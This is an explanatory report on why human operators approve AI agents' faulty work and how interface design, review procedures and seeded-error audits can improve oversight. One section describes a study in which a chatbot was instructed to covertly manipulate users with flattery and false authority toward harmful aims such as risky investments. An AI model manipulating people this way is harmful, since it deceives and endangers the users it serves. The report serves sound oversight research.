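Records of ordinary use can't easily replace such a test. Over the same few months, an agent makes more requests, the requests become familiar, and the operator gains more reason to trust it, so several of these changes could explain a rising approval rate.

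## Changing what the agent shows

If operators approve bad work because the screen hides what they need to see, a better screen should help. Redesigned action records have had mixed results. Designers can also have the agent state how sure it is, make its evidence easy to find, add a warning, or show how often it has been right on similar work.

Any of these could make operators stricter with right and wrong work alike. Operators get better at telling the two apart (a higher d′) only if what appears on the screen differs between them, or leads the operator to something that does. Suppose an operator can't check anything, rejects every change the agent marks as doubtful, and accepts the rest. If the agent marks 20% of both its right and its wrong changes, the operator accepts 80% of each, and d′ is zero. If it marks 10% of the right changes and 60% of the wrong ones, the operator accepts 90%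 and 40%, and d′ is about 1.5.

### Stated uncertainty

People respond strongly to how sure an answer sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers 4% of the time when they began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The rate for the neutral "I would answer it's" was also 68%, so people seem to treat an answer without a hedge as fairly confident. The rates come in steps of four points, so each is probably based on about 25 judgements, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

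Kim and colleagues tested hedges on right and wrong answers in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024). They had 404 online workers answer eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw an AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong, and everyone could search the web. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but".

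| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 1.57 |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy, so the additional answers people rejected must have been mainly wrong. A rough calculation from the averages suggests people accepted about 70% of wrong answers without hedges and a little over 50% with first-person hedges, while their acceptance of right answers hardly changed. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

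People seemed better at telling right answers from wrong ones, probably because the hedges prompted them to check other evidence. The hedges themselves couldn't show which answers to reject, because the researchers had placed them at random. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. They were about equally accurate on both, so the hedges may have made them more careful with every answer. Even so, they did no better than people who had no AI, and they took longer.

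When people can't or don't look elsewhere, a hedge helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, each with a percentage showing the system's certainty. They chose the claims so that certainty was unrelated to correctness. People still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. An agent that shows high certainty when it is wrong could therefore do more harm with a certainty display than without one.

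### Accuracy figures and similar past cases

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared several figures that an interface could show beside a prediction. They asked 272 Americans to judge from a table of facts whether a person earned more than $80,000. Participants made 40 decisions for a bonus and learned the result after each one. One group worked alone, and the others saw predictions from a model that was right 80% of the time. Some of these groups also saw the model's overall accuracy, its confidence in the prediction, or its accuracy for similar people. To produce the last figure, the researchers trained a second model to find the kinds of people the first one tended to misjudge.

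The odds in this table are relative to those of people who saw only the prediction, after adjustment for age and practice scores.

| Shown | Correct decisions | Odds of following a right prediction | Odds of following a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.9 |
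| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Showing overall accuracy didn't help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. People who saw it seem to have become more lenient, following both right and wrong predictions more often by about the same factor, although the rise for wrong predictions could be chance. Showing accuracy for similar people did help, and so did showing confidence, mainly because people rejected fewer right predictions. Neither significantly changed how many wrong predictions people accepted.

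This is because the researchers deliberately made the figures unreliable. The model was wrong in eight of the 40 cases, and they chose four of those because both figures were misleadingly high. In these four, showing the confidence score multiplied the odds of accepting the error by 2.8, and showing the similar-case figure multiplied them by 1.9. In the other four, the figures were suitably low, and showing them multiplied the odds by about 0.6. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. A figure that was low for most errors would have done better.

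*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by members of the same team, applies these results to doctors and describes the similar-case figure as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results don't support that. In those cases, people who saw the figure were more likely to accept the error than people who saw only the prediction. They accepted it less often than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference was not significant.

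For an agent, a similar-case figure still has a practical advantage, because a team can calculate it from its own records without relying on the model's assessment of itself. "18 of the last 20 changes to payment code were right" takes seconds to read and ties trust to a particular function, which Lee and See call specificity. But like a company name, it can't show which change is wrong. The team would also need to know how past changes turned out, including those that nobody questioned at the time.

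### Highlighted words and disclaimers

An interface can also mark the doubtful parts of an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail makes people more careful. The 192 participants answered hard medical questions with an AI that was wrong half the time, and could follow links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words.

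Participants who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often. The other two displays didn't raise agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also did less checking outside the AI's answer, perhaps because the scores made it feel as if someone had already checked. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The word shading may have misled people about what it measured. It showed how low a probability the model had assigned each word, which can differ from the model's uncertainty about the fact itself. The other two scores came from asking the model to rate itself, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of how the researchers measured uncertainty.

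The experiment by Bo and colleagues, in which highlighting mainly made people more cautious, also tested two simpler changes. One group saw the same reminder after every answer to verify the information because the model might not know the full context. Another group saw arguments that pointed to an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out themselves. The table covers law school questions on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. d′ and c were calculated from the pooled rates.

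| Shown | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Advice without a stated answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Only the disclaimer significantly raised the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed (p = .04), and it added little reading time. People took significantly longer with highlighted advice than with ordinary advice, and longest when they had to work out the unstated answer.

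There are good reasons to doubt this result. The same disclaimer appeared under right and wrong answers, so it could help only by making people think harder, yet they spent hardly any more time. The researchers tested several changes on several measures, and used just two law school questions. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio when people estimated beans in a jar, and final accuracy on the law school questions didn't differ significantly between the groups. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer, which a programmer reviewing 30 changes a day would see 30 times.

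### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources give people something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web. The last three columns were calculated from the reported averages.

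| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 58 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 64 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 | 79 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 | 82 |

A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Adding sources raised d′ by about 0.5 and barely changed leniency, so people accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones. They also took about 21 seconds longer per question. Explanations mainly made people more lenient, and adding one to the sources reversed most of the drop in wrong answers accepted.

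Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When people did open a source, they accepted 63.0% of wrong answers and 81.7% of right ones, compared with 75.8% and 74.8% when they didn't. People who click may be more careful anyway, so reading the sources may not explain all of the difference.

The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Li and Aral found that broken or invented links raise trust as much as valid ones, so a team that adds links to an agent's summaries should first test whether each link works and supports the claim beside it.

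Three of the AI's 12 explanations for wrong answers also contradicted themselves, which gave people a way to spot the error. In one, the AI stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident on particular questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. Still, none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so finding one was good evidence of an error.

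An agent that polishes its summary may remove this evidence without fixing the mistake. An interface could detect and display contradictions, for example when the summary lists all tests as passing but the log contains a failure. Leaving operators to find contradictions by questioning the agent may not be enough. In a smaller study of 16 people by the same team, one participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, and reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions. But when participants returned to their tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, they kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases.

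### Evidence on the same screen

In their fact-checking study, Warren and colleagues made evidence easier to reach. They put two documents on the same page as the AI's verdict, and participants could click to see the text. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

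Nearly everyone looked at the evidence. Only three participants never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for all eight claims. The convenience probably helped, but the researchers had also told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable. The equivalent in the refund example would be to show the test results beside the agent's summary instead of behind a link.

Explanations made no significant difference to which verdicts people used. Overall, participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, and d′ was about 1 in all three groups. But people without an explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%, against 55% and 57% in the other groups). The explanations seem to have replaced some reading without improving or harming people's judgement.

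The paper attributes people's success to the evidence, but every group had it, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without it. "Do more research" was also an easy choice because nobody had to do the research, whereas an operator who sends back a correct change creates real work.

Evidence can contain its own credibility cues. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so some participants tried to guess them from the writing. One said they sided with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the page identified a source as respectable.

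Participants who said they trusted the system more also followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425, which would account for about 18% of the variation between people. However, the paper also reports a negative correlation for each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These figures can't all be right, because the groups didn't differ significantly in trust or in how often they followed the advice. The negative figures may belong to the paper's result on trust and use of the evidence, since they average about −0.29, the correlation it reports there.

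Even if the 0.425 figure is correct, it combines right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show that people who trusted more accepted more errors. Participants also rated their trust after the task, so following the advice may have shaped their ratings.

### Marking manipulative language

The changes described so far help people judge a claim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026) tested an interface that marks how a chatbot is trying to persuade its users. In the experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to secretly pursue a harmful aim, such as nudging people towards risky investments.

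Half the participants used an ordinary chat window. After the third reply, the other half saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and tags appeared under replies that used tactics such as flattery or false authority. They could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and its possible aim.

People's beliefs moved towards the chatbot's aim by an average of 15.3 points out of 100 in the ordinary window and 3.3 points with the marks. The marks also lowered participants' belief in the chatbot's good intentions from 5.02 to 3.51 out of 7. Participants who saw the marks still cooperated without pushback in about 40% of their messages, so a person can apparently resist an argument without disputing it.

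This is a large effect on influence, but it doesn't show that people got better at telling manipulative chatbots from honest ones. Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so distrusting all of them was the right response. A test that included honest chatbots would show whether people also reject good advice that is mistakenly tagged. Nobody saw the initial notice without the tags, so the notice may have produced much of the effect by itself.

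The interface isn't ready for ordinary use either. Its tags came from the chatbot's own plan, because the researchers had made it choose a tactic before writing each reply. A team reviewing a commercial agent's summaries would have only the text, and the researchers had trouble detecting tactics that way. Two of them agreed only moderately when they labelled 100 replies, and a language model's labels agreed with theirs barely more than chance would produce (kappa of 0.01 to 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement).

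### Matching the change to the operator

Nobody has compared all these changes on an agent's work, so the matches below are partly inference. The table also includes showing arguments for and against an answer, which Palod and colleagues tested.

| What the operator can check | Change that suits | Effect on judgement | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence | Evidence on the same screen | d′ of about 1, but no group lacked evidence | The operator has time to read it |
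| The evidence | Links to sources | Better discrimination | The links support the claims, and the operator opens them |
| The evidence | A fixed disclaimer | Better discrimination on one task out of two | The operator hasn't learned to ignore it |
| Only part of it | Stated uncertainty | Better discrimination when people could search the web | The doubts fall mainly on wrong work, so that they direct the checking |
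| Only part of it | Flagged contradictions | Fewer errors accepted, in a comparison that wasn't randomised | Wrong work contains more contradictions than right work |
| None of it | Accuracy on similar past cases, or a confidence score | Better discrimination, mainly through fewer right outputs rejected | The figure is lower for most errors |
| None of it | Arguments for and against | Somewhat better discrimination, though d′ could have risen by chance | The arguments against are stronger when the work is wrong |
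| None of it | Marks on manipulative language | Less influence, with discrimination untested | A reliable way to detect the tactics |
| No situation yet | Highlighting of uncertain words | More caution in one study and more agreement in another | A measure that tracks whether claims are true |
| No situation for judging single outputs | Overall accuracy | Apparently more leniency | Useful mainly for choosing between agents |

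## Changing how operators review

A team that buys its agent from another company may have little control over what reviewers see on screen, but it can still decide what they do before they read the agent's work, how they train, and whether they find out which of their approvals were mistakes.

### Finding out who was right

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues tested how people's reliance on an adviser changes with its track record. In four experiments, people answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then received advice on five of them. The adviser was usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

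In the third experiment, the model answered the first four questions either all correctly or all incorrectly. Half of the 420 participants learned the right answer after each question. Separately, half had a conversation with the model, while the others saw only a one-line hint stating its answer. On the fifth question, the model was always wrong, and participants had initially answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer.

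| Model's record on the first four questions | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

People who got feedback followed the model much less if it had been wrong before. Without feedback, its record made no statistically significant difference (38% versus 48%).

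Every figure in the table is an overreliance rate, including the 67%. People who had watched the model get four answers right were the most likely to accept its first error. The feedback helped them judge how much to trust the model in general, but it didn't help them spot that error. An operator who gets accurate feedback about a good agent may therefore accept more of its errors, which can still be sensible if they are rare and do little enough harm.

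Conversations were also much more persuasive than hints: overall, 42% of people switched to the wrong answer after a conversation and 17% after a hint. A conversation adds arguments and replies as well as fluent wording, so the experiment doesn't show how much the wording contributed. The arguments also seem to have helped people judge the advice. On the first four questions, when people without feedback disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer after a conversation 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong (a d′ of about 0.9). After a hint, they switched 25% and 32% of the time, respectively. This comparison was exploratory and comes from questions on which people were confident. The people who had resisted the model's errors still didn't go on to distrust it.

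People who are unsure of their own answer are easier to mislead. In the first experiment, the last question was one that participants felt least sure about. Even after feedback on four consecutive errors by the model, 61% followed it, though Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, about 90% followed the model regardless of its record. Participants earned nothing for accuracy, but pay made people only somewhat more careful in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments.

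Programmers who learn of a mistake late or never are much more like the groups without feedback. A team can create some feedback by thoroughly testing a random sample of approved changes each week and telling the original reviewers the results. The sample should be random because reviewers who hear only about errors that customers report will think the agent is more reliable than it is. The feedback in these experiments was immediate and beyond dispute, so results that arrive weeks later may have less effect.

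Publishing the agent's error count may also correct trust less than it should. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool that made one, three or five errors in drawing ten diagrams, then summarised its results. Participants could bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. If participants expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, they should have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, so bids fell by 6 cents when the record justified a fall of 20. However, participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's.

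### Answering first and other forcing steps

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a task to make people think before they continue. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three in *To Trust or to Think*. One made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third hid it until they clicked a button.

The 199 participants had to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. The next table covers the cases where it got the ingredient wrong.

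| How people received the AI's suggestion | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI's error | Made a different error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately, with an explanation | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| After a forcing step | 27% | 48% | 26% |
| No AI | 49% | | |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance by 16 points, but people who used them still did much worse than people who had no AI. On the whole decision, including the choice of replacement, people followed the AI's errors 26% of the time with the forcing steps and 30% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

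Forcing didn't raise accuracy across all the meals, with people picking the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing step and 56% without one. Since forcing helped them when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the averages puts that fall at 72% to 67%. On those figures, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so people became somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, as well as less willing to accept suggestions in general. Forcing would therefore help a team where accepting an error does more harm than rejecting good work.

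Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64) but no more difficult. The benefits went mostly to people who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Those people also liked the forcing versions less than the ordinary ones. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three steps, so there's no evidence that answering first works better than a delay.

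Answering first doesn't protect people from advice that looks well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions on their own and then again with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers cases where their first answer differed from the model's, and the last two columns are calculated from the reported rates.

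| Did a cited source seem to support the model's answer? | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 34% | 8% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Yes | 77% | 65% | 0.4 | −0.6 |

When the physicians thought a citation supported wrong advice, they gave up a correct answer about two-thirds of the time. They made that judgment themselves, so those who already found the advice convincing may have read its sources more generously.

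Other attempts at forcing have had mixed results. In an experiment with 373 people described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. Whether AI gives the first or second opinion may also matter little for overall accuracy. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources in both cases.

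For longer work, a team could ask reviewers questions about the agent's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step, another had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no questions. The people who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered the what-if questions accepted the most. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had no questions, so the result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the assumptions questions reduced overreliance.

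The comparison between the two kinds of question has another weakness. A language model wrote the assumptions questions for each plan, whereas the what-if questions came from a template, so the assumptions questions may have worked better just because they were more specific. Participants nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful. The paper's adjusted analysis seems to show that the assumptions questions made people less accurate, but this is probably a coding error, because the same analysis also shows people as more accurate on faulty drafts, when the raw results show the opposite.

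Some easier steps, such as asking people to report their trust in the AI, do very little. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who had to do this accepted 34.8% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.2% for people who didn't.

### Training with failures

Reviewers can also see the agent fail during training, where mistakes do no harm. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid. Participants who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice significantly more than the others did. Those who checked less were more likely to follow a false diagnosis. The researchers expected such training to reduce complacency but not eliminate it.

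Experiencing automation failures in training seems to help people catch only the kind of failure they experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people use a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that set off no alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later monitored the plant more closely and made fewer omission errors (failures to act because the automation gave no warning). But they checked the system's diagnoses no more carefully than the second group and followed false ones just as often.

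For a coding agent, this suggests that practice with changes that crash may not help a reviewer notice that the agent corrected a rounding rule in only one place. Training should include the kinds of error the agent has made, such as a summary that reports an unfinished step as done. It should also include plenty of correct work, because Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures affect people more strongly than a run of good performance does. Reviewers who have seen mostly failures may start rejecting good changes.

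However, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with the experiments above if training reduces the bias without eliminating it.

The evidence on experience supports the same conclusion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more expert in a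 subject were no harder to mislead about it, but people with a high need for cognition were harder to mislead.

Training with failures has not yet been properly tested with language models. The closest trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave some physicians advice that contained errors and others advice that didn't. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those given advice with errors scored about 14 points lower. The newsletter concludes that education can't solve the problem, but all the physicians had received AI training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. General teaching about AI is also different from practice at catching its errors.

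In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants working with a coding agent caught more silent defects after they saw how their first three solutions had done. This is the best hint that such feedback helps people review a coding agent's work, but every participant saw those results, so ordinary practice could explain the improvement.

A simple warning takes less effort than training, and its wording may matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told people in a medical task how often an AI's recommendations were wrong. The warning protected them from the AI's bias better when it stressed the risk of error than when it expressed the same rate as accuracy.

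### Sensible measures without direct tests

Hiding the maker's name during review would take almost no effort. If a famous name makes reviewers more lenient, hiding it should remove that effect, though it won't help them tell one agent's good changes from its bad ones. Where one agent is better than another, the team should show reviewers each agent's measured error rate on similar work instead of the maker's name. Hiding the name will achieve little in a company that uses only one agent, or where reviewers recognise an agent by its style.

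A more ambitious measure is for operators to write acceptance criteria before reading the agent's summary. For the refund change, the programmer might write that a charge followed by an equal refund must leave a balance of zero, and that every part of the program must round the same way. The programmer would then test both, whatever the agent emphasised in its summary. Linear sequential unmasking is a similar procedure in which forensic examiners record what the evidence shows before learning case details that might sway them.

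This measure addresses a known weakness. Most of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did extra checks, but many of those checks could not have revealed the defect. The measure could still fail, because a programmer who shares the agent's misunderstanding will leave the same thing out of the criteria, and busy people may write vague criteria. Writing rules in advance also doesn't always make people stricter later, as Yan found with permission policies.

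The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions two further ideas from older research on automation: making people more accountable for their decisions, and varying their tasks so that they stay engaged. It also warns that people delegate work to AI because it's convenient, so they have a reason to resist anything that takes the convenience away. A team can only find out whether one of these measures works on its own reviewers by testing it.

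### A seeded-error audit

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also suggests that organisations test their employees periodically or run "reliance drills". A team can do this by planting errors in reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch.

Suppose the team seeds 40 errors and reviewers catch 26 of them. The detection rate is 26 ÷ 40 = 65%, and the overreliance rate is 35%. With only 40 errors, the estimate is rough. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 49% to 78%:

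interval = [p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is 0.65, n is 40 and z is 1.96. If 5% of the agent's next 1,000 outputs are wrong, the expected number of errors that slip through is:

1,000 × 5% × (1 − 0.65) = 17.5

That means about 17 or 18 undetected errors. The interval for the detection rate gives a range of about 11 to 25. The error rate is uncertain too. If the 5% came from finding 10 errors in a sample of 200 outputs, its interval is 2.7% to 9.0%. Even with a detection rate of exactly 65%, the number of undetected errors could then range from about 10 to 31.

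These figures are too low if seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones. If reviewers catch 65% of the seeded errors but only 40% of the agent's natural ones, they miss 30 natural errors, which is above the original range of 11 to 25. A larger audit wouldn't reveal this, because adding seeded errors would only give a more precise estimate of the catch rate for seeded errors, not natural ones.

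Past mistakes that someone approved are especially good errors to plant. Researchers have also built errors to resemble natural ones. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) used planted misinformation modelled on invented facts, outdated information and hidden malicious instructions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which researchers moved 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category, so that the errors were plausible and not obvious.

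The team can check whether reviewers catch seeded errors about as often as real ones by having two people review the same changes independently. Suppose the second reviewer finds 18 real errors, 12 of which the first reviewer also found. The first reviewer's detection rate on those 18 errors is 67%, close to the audit's 65%. This estimate is still slightly optimistic, because both reviewers may have missed the hardest errors.

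The audit also has to count how often reviewers reject correct changes. Suppose reviewers accepted 94% of correct changes in the first audit, and a stern email from a manager then raises detection to 80% but lowers acceptance of correct changes to 80%. Overreliance falls from 35% to 20%, but d′ also falls, from about 1.9 to 1.7, so the reviewers have only become stricter.

Reviewers should know that audits happen, but not when or which changes they cover. Someone outside the review has to keep a list of the planted errors so that none reaches customers. The team should plant only a few, since adding 40 errors to 1,000 outputs that already contain 50 raises the error rate from 5% to almost 9%, which could make reviewers stricter than usual.

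To decide what to change, the team should find out how reviewers missed each of the 14 errors. Logs and short interviews can place most of them in one of these groups:

| What happened | What to try next |
|---|---|
| The reviewer never opened the relevant code | Show the evidence beside the summary, or give each reviewer fewer changes |
| The reviewer ran checks that could not reveal the error | Have reviewers write acceptance criteria first |
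| The evidence was on the screen, but the reviewer didn't recognise the error | Train reviewers on that kind of failure |
| Reviewers missed it more often under a well-known name or with a polished summary | Hide the name, or shorten the summary |

The last row needs a comparison, because reviewers can't reliably say whether a name or a polished summary influenced their judgment. The team could show the name on a randomly chosen half of the seeded errors. But with 20 errors in each half, the detection rates would have to differ by about 30 percentage points to rule out chance.

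Other habits may help explain the misses. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises the planted-misinformation study, in which 77 people worked on a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. People who accepted a lot of the misinformation tended to skip the task instructions and copy whole paragraphs, and they sometimes accepted a claim even after hesitating over it. People who accepted little of it read the task carefully first. These are correlations, so requiring everyone to read the instructions may not make them more careful.

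After changing one thing, the team should repeat the audit with new errors, because reviewers may remember the old ones. The simplest way to keep the difficulty equal is to prepare 80 errors at the start and split them at random between the two audits. If possible, half of the reviewers should switch to the new procedure while the others keep the old one, so that the team doesn't mistake the effect of a new agent version or a quiet month for the effect of the change.

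Two audits of 40 errors each can detect only a large improvement. If reviewers catch 26 errors in the first audit and 32 in the second, the detection rate rises by 15 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 34. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 65% to 80%, the team needs about 135 errors in each audit, and more if reviewers differ widely in how strict they are. A team that can seed only 40 errors a month would need three to four months of results before the change and as many after it.
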